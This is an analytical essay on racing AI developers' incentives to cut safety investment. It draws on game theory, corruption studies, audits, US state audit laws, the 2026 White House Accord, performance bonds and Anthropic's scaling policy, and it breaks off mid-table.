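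Corruption most resembles the AI case where people's behaviour depends on what they expect others to do. The Global Anticorruption Blog's *Corruption is BOTH a “Principal-Agent Problem” AND a “Collective Action Problem”* (2015) distinguishes between settings where people gain by defecting whatever others do and settings where honesty and dishonesty are both self-reinforcing. These correspond to the two versions of the two-developer game, and the post treats corruption as more often the second kind. A developer that would invest in safety if its rivals did is in much the same position as an official who would be honest if colleagues were.

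In both cases, would-be enforcers may also have mixed motives. Marquette and Peiffer cite a study of South Africa, where at least ten government agencies had a part in fighting corruption. The agencies coordinated badly, and the study's author argues that the arrangement survived for political reasons. A government that wanted to look strict about AI without slowing its own companies could similarly divide the work among several weak regulators.

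The comparison between corruption and a race among AI developers fails on a more basic point. Corruption is usually defined as the abuse of entrusted power for private gain, and the Global Anticorruption Blog points out that somebody must have entrusted that power. Corruption is therefore always an agency problem, whatever else it is. This is a good reply to people who say that corruption is *not* an agency problem, but it does not apply to the AI race because nobody entrusted the race to the developers. A corrupt ministry already has a principal, however negligent, while one for the developers has to be found or created.

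Bribery is also generally illegal, so a court could punish any that an inspector uncovers. A developer that shortens its safety tests, however, may not have broken any rule. In that case, monitoring can embarrass the developer or inform its rivals, but it cannot lead to a penalty until someone sets a standard.

In other respects the AI problem looks easier. The AI race involves only a handful of companies, and small groups tend to cooperate more easily. Reducing corruption in a country can require hundreds of thousands of officials and many millions of citizens to change their expectations of one another. A regulator of AI is also not a competitor in the race, whereas in a corrupt state the police officer who should arrest a bribe-taker may be taking bribes himself.

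The argument that corruption is useful to people also applies to AI developers. If people bribe a clerk because there is no other way to get a permit, persuading them that their neighbours are honest will not get them a permit. Faster releases bring developers revenue and please investors. These gains are part of the 5 or the 8 that a developer receives when it alone cuts safety investment, and more trust between developers would not reduce them.

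### If everyone could see everything

We can test the sceptic's claims by asking whether underinvestment would vanish if all effort were visible. Suppose developer A chooses its effort level first, and developer B sees that choice before making its own.

In the prisoner's dilemma version, B cuts regardless of what A has done. A can predict this, so it expects a payoff of 3 if it cuts and 1 if it doesn't, and it cuts. Both end up with 3 even though nothing was hidden.

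In the assurance version, B does best by copying A. A therefore gets 6 if it invests and 3 if it doesn't, so it invests. Both get 6 without any threats or punishment.

Monitoring therefore needs a principal in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the assurance game, where the rival can use the monitor's report and its own payoffs give it a reason to respond.

Real monitors make mistakes, so the accuracy of their reports matters. A developer in the assurance version invests if it puts a probability of at least two-thirds on its rival investing. Suppose it starts at one-half and then receives a report on its rival that is right with probability *a*, whichever choice the rival has made. A favourable report raises the developer's estimate to *a*, so the report must be right at least two-thirds of the time to persuade it to invest. A more suspicious developer needs a more accurate report. If it starts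 at one-third, a favourable report raises its estimate to *a*/(2 − *a*), so the report must be right at least 80 percent of the time.

Visibility does not guarantee a good outcome even in the assurance game. If both developers are already cutting safety investment, each will see the other doing so and have good reason to continue. A developer that wrongly trusted its rival would stop investing once it learned the truth. What becomes visible also matters. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, revealing who is ahead can do harm.

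By the same test, a developer can be responding to its rivals and also hiding something. In either version, a developer that cuts does better if its rival invests, getting 8 in the prisoner's dilemma or 5 in the assurance version instead of 3, so it would like its rival to think it is careful. An announcement of good intentions is therefore hard to believe even in the assurance version, because a developer that was afraid to invest would make the same announcement. If the developers had an enforceable agreement, the temptation to cut in secret would be even greater in the prisoner's dilemma version, where the lone cutter gets 8. Cutting in response to rivals and shirking in secret can come from the same calculation, as Marquette and Peiffer say of corruption.

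Some governments and boards want to win, but others do not. A government with both developers in its territory might care only about their combined payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma version, that payoff is 12 if both invest, 9 if one cuts and 6 if both cut, so the government would prefer that both invest even if it did not care about the public. If it charged each cutter 3, cutting would bring 5 against a rival that invests and 0 against one that cuts, compared with 6 and 1 from investing. Both developers would then invest. The government would need the inspector's report, which was useless on its own, to identify which developers to charge.

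If the two developers are in different countries and each government wants only its own developer to do well, the governments have the same payoffs as the companies. Each would rather let its developer cut safety investment, so the governments face the same collective action problem. The sceptic's argument is therefore much stronger for a race between countries than for a race within one.

A board can solve the agency problem inside its company without changing the race. Suppose the directors of one developer want more safety and can see and control everything their company does. If the rival is cutting safety, the only change they can make is to invest in it themselves, which lowers their own owners' payoff from 3 to 1. They may decide to do that, but they cannot make the rival follow.

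### What an outsider can do for a team

Holmstrom reached a related conclusion in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). The members of a team produce something together, and each bears the burden of his own effort. The central theorem, as Rasmusen (1987) states it, is that no contract allocating all of the team's output to its members can induce them to choose the efficient levels of effort.

Suppose a team of three produces output equal to the sum of its members' efforts. Effort *e* costs a member *e*²/2, and each member receives a third of the output. Each extra unit of effort adds one unit of output, and the marginal cost of effort is *e*, so the efficient level is 1. But a member keeps only a third of what he adds, so he chooses *e* to maximise *e*/3 − *e*²/2, which gives *e* = 1/3.

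The team then produces 1 instead of 3. Each member receives 1/3 and bears a cost of 1/18, which leaves him about 0.28. If all three made the efficient effort, each would receive 1 and bear a cost of 1/2, which would leave him 0.5. That outcome is not stable, because a member who cut his effort to 1/3 while the others kept theirs unchanged would be left with about 0.72.

Other ways of dividing the output do not help. To have full incentives, each member must gain a whole unit for every unit he adds. That requires three units of reward for each unit of output, and there is only one to hand out. The proof in Border's *Moral hazard in teams* shows why a cleverer rule, such as a bonus for reaching a target, fails too. Suppose output falls short of the efficient level by a small amount *ε*. Any one of the three could have caused the shortfall, and each would have saved roughly *ε* in effort by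 doing so. To deter them all, the rule would have to cut each member's pay by about *ε*, or 3*ε* altogether, but the members' total pay falls by exactly *ε*.

An outsider can make up the difference by keeping some of the output. In Baik's contract, the members share the efficient output if they produce it. If they fall short, they receive nothing and the principal keeps what they produced. In the example, each member would receive 1 if output reached 3. If the others make full effort, a member nets 0.5 by doing the same and cannot gain by doing less.

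With this contract, the outsider has turned the problem into an assurance game, in which the members still need confidence in one another. If the other two do nothing, a member would have to supply all 3 units himself, at a cost of 4.5, to earn a payment of 1, so he does better to do nothing too. The outsider may also be tempted to pay a member to fall slightly short. If output came to just under 3, the outsider would keep almost all of it, so he could afford to offer that member 1.5.

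*Holmstrom (1999)*, a set of notes on his later work, mentions the solution of Alchian and Demsetz (1972), which relies on monitoring. If somebody can measure each member's effort, pay can depend on that effort instead of the team's total output. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) adds that a team whose members work together repeatedly can itself enforce suitable bonuses.

Holmstrom's theorem does not apply directly to AI safety, because safety is not an output that developers divide among themselves. If one developer's caution prevents an accident that would have hurt all three, each benefits in full. But the underlying problem is the same. Suppose each developer gains 1 from every unit of safety that any of them provides, and providing *e* units costs the provider *e*²/2. Each developer will provide 1 unit, because it counts only its own gain. The efficient amount is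 3 units each, because every unit benefits all three developers, so each provides a third of the efficient amount, as in the team.

An outsider cannot withhold this kind of safety from a careless developer, so it would have to withhold something else, such as a licence, a government contract or a deposit. If each developer can be monitored separately, no outsider needs to keep the forfeited money, because it can go to the other developer. Suppose a court in the prisoner's dilemma version made a lone cutter pay 2.5 to the developer that had invested. The cutter would be left with 5.5 and the investor would have 3.5. A developer would then do better to invest whether its rival invested (6 against 5.5) or cut (3.5 against 3). Keeping all the money between the two developers could not work in a team where people see only the total. Even with separate monitoring, somebody must be able to make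 the cutter pay.

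## Audits of developers

In a race between AI developers, an audit can uncover breaches of a rule so that an enforcer can punish them. It can also show each developer that its rivals are keeping to a standard, so that none of them cuts safety investment for fear that the others will. An enforcer wants evidence that would stand up in court and can usually wait for it. Rivals have to decide now how careful to be, so a slow report is much less useful to them.

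### Catching breaches for an enforcer

In the prisoner's dilemma version of the two-developer game, cutting safety investment gains a developer 2 whatever its rival does. Suppose an auditor detects a cut with probability *q*, and a regulator then fines the developer *F*. Cutting now costs the developer *qF* on average, so it does better to invest if

*qF* > 2

Under the deterrence condition, the probability of detection times the penalty must exceed the gain from cutting. A charge of 3 is enough when an inspector sees everything, but a real auditor must detect more than two-thirds of cuts for it to work. If the auditor detects one cut in ten, the fine has to exceed 20, which is more than three times what a careful developer earns in the game. No company can pay more than it has, so a larger fine can't always make up for a low detection rate.

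False alarms also weaken deterrence. If the auditor wrongly accuses a careful developer with probability *f*, a developer that invests also faces an expected fine, and the condition becomes (*q* − *f*)*F* > 2. If an auditor detects 60 percent of cuts but also accuses 20 percent of careful developers, the fine must exceed 5 to deter cuts. Without the false alarms, a fine of about 3.4 would be enough.

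The assurance version needs less enforcement, because a developer that trusts its rival to invest already prefers to invest. If a developer assigns probability *p* to its rival investing, it expects 1 + 5*p* from investing and 3 + 2*p* − *qF* from cutting. It therefore invests when *p* is above (2 − *qF*)/3. An expected penalty of 1 is too small to change a developer's choice in the prisoner's dilemma, but here it lowers the threshold for *p* from two-thirds to one-third.

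### Reassuring rivals

Without an enforcer, a developer can punish its rival's cut in safety investment by cutting its own. Suppose the two developers play the prisoner's dilemma version repeatedly, and each values a payoff in the next period at 0.8 times the same payoff now. This discount factor can reflect both impatience and the chance that the race will end. Each developer invests until it learns that the other has cut, then cuts permanently. Let *L* be the detection lag, the number of periods a developer can cut before its rival finds out and responds.

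A developer that always invests gets 6 per period, which is worth 6/(1 − 0.8) = 30 in total. One that cuts gets 8 for *L* periods and 3 in every period after that. Multiplying both totals by 0.2 to turn them into averages per period, we find that it does better to keep investing if

6 ≥ 8(1 − 0.8^*L*) + 3 × 0.8^*L*

which simplifies to 0.8^*L* ≥ 0.4. Since 0.8 to the fourth power is about 0.41, a lag of four periods works, though only just: cutting would be worth 29.8 against 30. With a lag of five periods the power falls to 0.33 and cutting is worth 31.8, so restraint collapses. The threat of retaliation is credible because a developer whose rival is cutting does best to cut as well.

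The longest detection lag that still sustains restraint shrinks quickly if the developers care less about later periods. With a discount factor of 0.6, they can sustain restraint only if they detect a cut after a single period.

The timing of inspections matters as well as their frequency. If an inspector comes every fifth period, a developer has five safe periods after each visit, and restraint fails. If the inspector instead has a one-in-five chance of coming in any period, the average wait is still five periods, but cutting is worth only 28.9 and restraint holds. A developer that cuts might earn 8 per period for a long time, but there is a fair chance that an inspection will end this in the next period.

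If retaliation is permanent, a single false alarm from an audit would end restraint for good and leave both developers with a payoff of 3. They might therefore prefer a milder punishment, such as cutting safety investment for a few periods and then trying restraint again, but this would deter less.

Developers are especially able to hide capabilities they have not yet released. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model of two profit-seeking firms to cover this case. A firm sees its rival's new capabilities only when the rival deploys them, after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly starts racing can advance at speed 1 during the lag while its rival continues at the safe speed *g*, which gives it a lead of (1 − *g*) times the lag. Once the rival notices, it can race too, but it cannot close the gap. In the two-developer game, by contrast, a developer that cuts safety investment loses its advantage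 as soon as its rival responds.

How much secrecy the firms can tolerate depends on the hazard, the rate at which racing leads to disasters:

- If the hazard is low, the firms race however short the lag is.
- If it is intermediate, they can sustain a safe pace only when the lag is below some maximum.
- If it is high, they can sustain a safe pace at any lag, because racing isn't worthwhile even for a firm that nobody is watching.

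Measure the lag in units of the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. With the profit and discount rates from the example in which the intermediate range runs from 0.5 to 1, and a constant hazard above the safety threshold, the paper's formula gives a maximum lag of about 0.09 when the hazard is 0.6 and about 0.61 when it is 0.9. The firms can therefore tolerate much slower audits when they themselves have more to fear from a disaster.

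Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance to evaluators inside their laboratories. Prompt disclosure doesn't guarantee restraint, since both firms racing remains an equilibrium whatever the delay in disclosure. Their model assumes that a system poses no danger until its maker deploys it. If undeployed systems can also cause disasters, hidden development exposes the rival to a risk it cannot see.

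### When the audited company pays

An auditor's incentives matter as well as its accuracy. Suppose an auditor finds that a developer is cutting safety investment, and that reporting this would lose it future fees worth *R*. If it stays silent, there is a probability *b* that somebody will check its work and impose a penalty *K*. The auditor does better to report the truth only if *bK* is greater than *R*, which is the deterrence condition applied to the auditor. If nobody checks, *b* is zero, and the auditor does better to stay silent whenever reporting would lose it any future fees.

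An auditor who would refuse to lie at any price may not help if the developer can choose another one. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises several recent proposals for private oversight of AI on this ground, since developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. It recommends compulsory liability insurance instead, so that the insurer's own money depends on the assessment.

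Careful developers lose from lenient audits too. Suppose a developer in the assurance version initially thinks its rival is equally likely to invest or cut. An auditor always clears a developer that invests, and has probability *m* of clearing one that cuts. After a favourable report, the first developer puts the probability that its rival is investing at 1/(1 + *m*). This reaches the necessary two-thirds only if *m* is at most one-half, so the auditor has to catch at least half of the cutters. If the auditor clears everyone, the probability stays at one-half, and a careful developer cannot use the audit to prove that it is careful.

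*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested whether different incentives make auditors more honest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers randomly assigned 473 plants to either this system or a reformed one for two years. Under the reformed system, plants could no longer choose their auditors. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated a random sample of their measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

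Auditors under the old system tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, when the true figures were typically higher. Auditors under the reformed system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants they audited responded by reducing their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations.

This is strong evidence that the old arrangement corrupted the reports and that better incentives can change what the audited firms do. We can't tell which part of the reform mattered most, because the researchers introduced the random assignment, the central fund and the repeat measurements together. The reform would be harder to copy for AI. A second inspector can put a probe into the same chimney and compare the two readings, but nobody has a comparable instrument for the safety of an AI model. Gujarat also had a legal limit to compare each reading with.

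### Paying auditors to be vigilant

Even if the developer no longer controls the auditor's fee, someone must still decide what the auditor should be paid for. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) study this question in a model of "regulatory markets", where a government licenses private regulators and every AI company must use one. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good tools and staff, which costs it 1. A regulator that does not invest never detects unsafe behaviour. The AI companies see how thorough their regulator is before they decide how careful to be.

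The most important case is one in which companies are careful under a thorough regulator and careless under a cursory one. Suppose the government has 1.2 to spend on each regulator. The regulators then earn the following amounts:

| How the government pays | Thorough regulator | Cursory regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Bounty for catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| Fee that it takes back if the regulator misses an unsafe company | 0.2 | 0 |

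A flat fee fails because thorough and cursory regulators both receive it, so the cursory one is always better off by the 1 it saves, however large the fee is.

A bounty does not sustain thorough regulation, although it looks more promising because only a thorough regulator can earn one. When companies see that a regulator is thorough, they behave safely and leave it nothing to catch. The regulator has paid for its tools but receives no bounty, so it stops investing, and the companies become careless again. Bova and colleagues compare the result to the position of credit rating agencies before the 2007–8 financial crisis, when new risks went largely unnoticed.

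One proposed solution, called "vigilant incentives", is to pay regulators for deterrence. Every regulator receives a fee, but the government takes it back if it discovers that the regulator failed to detect unsafe behaviour. The fee needs to be only slightly larger than the cost of being thorough. If a cursory regulator would still keep its fee with probability *k*, through luck or an occasional detection, the fee must exceed 1/(1 − *k*) times that cost.

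Bova and colleagues also simulate 50 regulators and 50 companies that tend to copy their more successful peers. In the long run, no regulators invest in good tools with bounties, but many, though not all, do with vigilant incentives. One obstacle is that a thorough regulator in the simulation detects only 60 percent of unsafe behaviour. If the companies it oversees are careless whatever it does, it will probably lose its fee, and it earns about −0.57 on average, compared with 0 for a cursory regulator. Vigilant incentives are therefore better at preserving good behaviour than at establishing it. A much larger fee would help, but it would also encourage strict regulation where the risks are too low to justify it.

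Vigilant incentives depend on someone discovering what the regulator missed. Bova and colleagues accept that the government would need its own capacity to monitor the market. In Gujarat, the repeat measurements served this purpose. For AI, the government might learn of a failure only after an accident, when taking away the regulator's fee would be too late to prevent it.

### What an AI audit can establish

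Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside experts should verify the most advanced developers' claims about safety and security and compare their practices with relevant standards, using information the companies do not publish. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they stand to benefit if auditing grows and have experience of its difficulties.

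They argue that auditors should examine the whole company as well as its models. A model can cause harm inside the company before any customer has access to it, and good test results mean little if managers are free to ignore them. Auditors may therefore need to interview staff and to see models' inner workings, training methods, records of decisions and how computing power is divided between uses. The figures for computing power are particularly relevant to a race because they show part of what a developer spends on safety, though not whether the money is well spent.

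The paper describes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all developers of advanced AI. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about particular systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors at this level have more access to confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine its risks more broadly. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, for both technical and organisational reasons. Level 4 is the only level at which auditors can rule out that the company has deceived them about something important.

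This limits both uses of an audit. Today's auditors may well notice that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, because the results would be missing from its records. They are much less likely to find a training run that managers have deliberately hidden. In the deterrence condition, *q* is therefore lowest for the breaches that a developer tries hardest to hide. A suspicious rival also has little reason to accept a favourable report if the company could have misled the auditor.

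Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's findings may become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and the software around them. They propose that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions are no longer met. Auditors would assess slow-moving matters, such as governance, in depth at regular intervals, review major changes as they happen, and use automated tools to follow the parts of a system that change fastest. In the repeated game, this would shorten the detection lag.

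Publishing a full audit report would give rivals the most information, but it could also reveal trade secrets to them and help thieves. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to boards, executives and sometimes regulators, and a summary to everyone else. This arrangement suits an enforcer better than a rival, who has to trust the auditor's summary without seeing the evidence.

To make that trust more reasonable, they recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that people wait before moving between audit work and the industry, and that standard terms prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for an independent oversight body modelled on the one for auditors of American public companies.

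### What the law requires

American states have begun to regulate AI audits, but most of the obligations have yet to take effect.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | July 2026 | 9 September 2026 | 29 September 2026 |
| Applies to | Large developers of frontier models | People and organisations that audit AI | Six companies |
| Duty to have an audit | Every year from 2028 | None | Voluntary commitment |
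| Sanctions | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Removal from the register and referral for enforcement | None |

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The comparable laws in California and New York do not require annual audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The duty applies to companies with revenue of over $500 million.

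These companies must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their models from theft and manage the risks of using them internally. Since each developer writes its own framework, two developers could pass their audits while taking quite different amounts of care. The Act therefore requires all of them to have plans and submit to audits, but does much less to set a common level of safety investment.

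The fines look small beside the possible gains. According to a summary by the software vendor Carahsoft, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $3 million in just over two days. If releasing a model a few weeks early is worth more than $3 million, a single fine would not satisfy the deterrence condition even if detection were certain. A developer might still fear bad publicity, or lawsuits that rely on the auditor's findings.

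The Act may do more to reassure rivals because it includes rules on publishing audit results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). But the audits are annual, so if each period in the repeated game lasted three months, a developer that cut safety just after one audit would have four periods before the next. Four periods is the longest lag at which restraint holds, and any delay in publishing the results would make the lag too long.

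Illinois also leaves developers to hire their own auditors, which recreates the conflict of interest that the Gujarat trial exposed. California's new laws regulate the auditors themselves. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, AB 1405 creates a compulsory register for anyone who audits AI companies' compliance with state law. Auditors may not take a job if a financial or other interest would likely impair their objectivity, and they may not assess their own earlier work. They may not assign anyone who, in the previous twelve months, had significant responsibility at the company for the matters under review. SB 813 adds a voluntary scheme under which the state recognises qualified auditors as "independent verification organizations".

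Neither law requires a developer to have an audit. The incentive to have one comes mainly from the courts. If somebody sues a company over harm its model caused, an audit under SB 813 is relevant to the case but does not settle it. This is much weaker than the protection from lawsuits that the Institute for Law & AI describes in its account of the bill. It is also less dangerous, because a company that could gain immunity through a favourable report would have a strong reason to look for a lenient auditor.

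California's AB 1405 set a deadline of 1 January 2029 for the auditor register, but on 18 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the responsible agency to open it in 2027. The agency must also publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027. It must advise him by 16 November 2026 on stronger measures, including independent verification of developers' safety frameworks and a government-verified "kill switch" for the most advanced models. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in 2029.

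Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because it feared a patchwork of standards, while OpenAI supported them and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements. A bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verification organisations that report to federal overseers. It would come closer to a common national rule, but the Institute for Law & AI includes it among the proposals that would typically let developers choose and pay their own examiners.

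### The White House Accord

The widest commitment to auditing so far is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under its four layers of oversight, as described by Gan, each company is to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, have an internal team check that these controls work, engage an independent external auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The text mentions that governments might later make these steps law, but it contains no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop AI.

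Gan applies his model of racing labs to the Accord by assuming that its audits lead every lab to devote more of its computing power to safety. Raising that share from 5 to 10 percent lowers the probability of catastrophe in the model from 75 to 67.5 percent. With a 25 percent share, the probability is still 53.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent for the same share under a common rule on research.

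Part of the reason is that labs race faster when safety research lowers the danger of each step, because they have less to lose by hurrying. The share of computing power that goes to capabilities research rises from 50 to 75 percent. Gan's equations imply that the probability of catastrophe would be about 46 percent if the labs kept that share at 50 percent, so the faster race undoes roughly a quarter of the improvement. Most of the remaining difference from 4.1 percent comes from the labs racing at all.

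The same thing happens if audits make safety research more productive instead of increasing the amount of research. A 25 percent improvement in productivity would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept the same speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66 percent.

These figures provide little evidence of how well the Accord itself will work. Gan assumes that the labs adopt the higher safety shares, whereas the Accord sets no share and may lead to a much smaller increase. He does not model audit quality, so a thorough examiner and one who approves everything would have the same effect in his model. The probabilities also depend on his starting assumptions about the speed and danger of the race.

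The labs would probably speed up less than the model predicts. When the labs devote 25 percent of their computing power to safety and 75 percent to capabilities research, they have none left to serve customers. They can do this only because Gan leaves income from customers out of the labs' payoffs. A real company would need that income to pay for its computers.

A more basic limitation is that each lab in the model chooses one research share and keeps it throughout. A lab cannot slow down when an audit shows that its rivals are being careful, or speed up when an audit exposes a breach. The model therefore leaves out the reassurance that might allow rivals to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh find that such reassurance can sustain a safe pace when the hazard is high enough and detection is quick. But the Accord does little to provide it, since the companies did not agree to publish their audit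 results.

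## Bonds, pledges and insurance

If no regulator can fine a developer for cutting safety investment, the developer can post a performance bond, as a roofer might with part of his fee. The bond is a sum that a party hands over, or has someone guarantee, before starting work, and forfeits if it breaks a stated promise.

*Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) proposed a bond for police officers and inspectors who might take bribes. A recruit would pay an entrance fee roughly equal to what he could gain from misconduct. His salary would include the interest on the fee, and he would get the fee back as a pension unless his employer dismissed him for misconduct. An honest officer would lose nothing over his career. Deferred pay works in much the same way.

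Bonds are easy to confuse with other ways of making carelessness expensive:

| | When the money is committed | What triggers the loss | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance bond | Before the work starts | A breach of the promise | The party that made the promise |
| Fine | After the breach | A breach of the law | The offender, up to what it can pay |
| Reputation | Never | Other people's loss of trust | The party that made the promise |
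| Liability insurance | Before any harm, as a premium | A successful claim for harm | The insurer, up to the policy limit |

A fine and a bond of the same size deter equally well if the offender can pay the fine. But only an authority with legal power over a developer can fine it, whereas any company can offer a bond.

### Why one bond is not enough

In the prisoner's dilemma version of the two-developer game, a developer gains 2 by cutting. If an auditor detects half of all cuts, the deterrence condition implies that investing is the better choice whenever the bond is above 4. With a bond of 5, a developer whose rival invests expects 5.5 from cutting and 6 from investing. If the rival cuts, the developer expects 0.5 from cutting and 1 from investing.

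The bond therefore changes the incentives of only the developer that posts it. An unbonded rival still cuts and gets 8, while the bonded developer keeps its promise and gets 1, instead of the 3 it would have got without the promise. The developer can foresee this, so it will not post a bond alone.

Suppose each developer can lodge its bond with an escrow agent, a neutral third party, on the condition that neither bond takes effect unless both arrive. A developer whose rival also lodges a bond gets 6 instead of 3. If the rival doesn't, the agent returns the deposit and the developer gets 3, the same as if it had lodged nothing. Lodging the bond can only help, so both developers have reason to do it, and both then invest and get 6. Neither has to trust the other beforehand. Bonding can therefore solve the prisoner's dilemma when it is reciprocal. The condition is essential because, if developer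 A's bond took effect at once and developer B only promised to follow, B would do better to break its promise and get 8.

In the assurance version, a single bond can be enough to get both developers to invest. A developer with a bond of 5 will invest even if its rival cuts. A rival that sees the bond knows this and invests too, because it gets 6 by investing and 5 by cutting. A company that binds itself alone will therefore lead some rivals to follow and invite others to take advantage.

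Reciprocal bonds have costs. If tying up a bond of 5 costs each developer 10 percent of that amount, each is left with 5.5, which is still much better than the 3 it would get without the bonds. False alarms can do more damage. If the auditor detects 50 percent of cuts but also wrongly accuses 10 percent of careful developers, the bond has to exceed 5, and a careful developer loses about 0.5 on average. If the auditor wrongly accuses 30 percent of careful developers, the bond has to exceed 10, and the average loss is 3, so the developers gain nothing from the arrangement.

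With more than two developers, one may refuse to join in the hope that the others will go ahead without it. A company that is behind might also prefer a race to everyone slowing down, in which case no reciprocal offer would attract it. A government can deal with both kinds of hold-out by requiring every developer to post a bond before it can operate.

### When the harm exceeds the company

Courts cannot take more than a company owns, so bonds may be useful even when developers are legally liable for all the harm they cause. Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that this limit weakens a company's reason to buy insurance as well as its reason to be careful.

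Suppose a developer gains 2 by cutting safety investment, but the cut raises the probability of an accident by one percentage point. Liability outweighs the gain only if the developer stands to lose more than 200 in an accident. A developer with assets of 50 can lose no more than that, so cutting raises its expected loss by only 0.5, and it cuts.

The bond needs to be only slightly above 4, because the developer forfeits it whenever the auditor detects a cut, whether or not an accident follows. The auditor detects half of all cuts, while only one in a hundred leads to an accident. A developer that could never pay for the harm it might cause can therefore still post a bond large enough to keep it careful, as long as somebody can observe the cut.

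A catastrophe might also leave no court, claimants or company. In that case, the developer has to pay before the harm occurs. A bond could make it pay for skipping a promised test, releasing a model before a review is complete, running a larger training job than it declared or turning away an auditor. But a developer could follow every such rule and still build something dangerous, whereas liability also covers dangers that the rules didn't anticipate.

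The largest AI companies are much richer than the firms usually discussed in work on this problem. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion shortly after its stock market debut in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It could pay for most accidents. But much of that value consists of expected future profits, which could vanish in the same disaster that produced the claims, while cash in escrow would remain available.

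Somebody has to hold the cash and decide when a developer has forfeited it. If forfeited money goes to the rival, each developer gains as much from false alarms as it loses, on average, but each has a reason to accuse the other. A government that keeps the money gains by finding breaches, though it may be reluctant to punish a company it wants to see win. A bank has neither motive but cannot judge a safety test, so it could hold the bonds while an independent auditor judges breaches, with forfeited money going to a fund that none of these parties controls. The auditor would need even more protection from the developers' influence than usual, because large sums would depend on its verdicts.

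### Compulsory bonds in oil, gas and mining

Oil and gas producers have long been able to abandon old wells by going bankrupt. A 2001 Texas law moved the state towards requiring a bond or similar security from every producer. A blanket bond was $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for up to 99 and $250,000 for 100 or more. Most producers could buy one from a surety company, which guarantees the payment for a premium and can refuse a firm with a poor record.

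*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) uses the state's administrative records to compare producers before and after they became subject to the requirement. Among small firms, environmental outcomes improved substantially and production fell. According to an earlier version of the paper, about 6 percent of producers left the market immediately, mostly small firms with worse environmental records. Among the smallest 80 percent of the firms that stayed, oil production fell by about 4 percent. We would expect this if the chance to escape clean-up costs through bankruptcy had been subsidising small firms.

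This is good evidence that compulsory bonds can change behaviour as well as pay for damage. It does not test reciprocity, because one producer's leaking well does not push its neighbours to let theirs leak. Regulators also know roughly what it costs to plug a well and can see whether a producer has done it.

Regulators often set bonds too low. The US Government Accountability Office (2019) found that bonds for wells on federal land averaged $2,122 per well in 2018, while reclaiming a well cost from about $20,000 to $145,000. Most bonds were at regulatory minimums dating from the 1950s and 1960s. The gain from releasing an AI system early can grow several times over in a year, so a fixed bond might become too small within months.

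Coal mining shows the risk of letting companies guarantee their own obligations. Since 1977, federal law has required coal companies to post bonds for restoring the land they mine, but regulators could let financially strong companies "self-bond", or promise to pay without putting up collateral. Three of the largest, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with self-bonds outstanding. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office suggested that Congress consider ending the practice.

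### Anthropic's promise to pause

An AI company that publicly promises to pause is also offering a bond, but its only collateral is its reputation. If the public has an even chance of discovering a breach, the promise deters one only if the company expects to lose more than 4 in customers, staff and goodwill when discovered. Nobody knows the size of that loss in advance. The company can also revise its promise before it comes due, and people may forgive a revision more readily than a breach.

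The best-known example is the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The policy grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels" and required stricter ones as models became more capable. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI.

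| Version | Effective | Main change to the promise |
|---|---|---|
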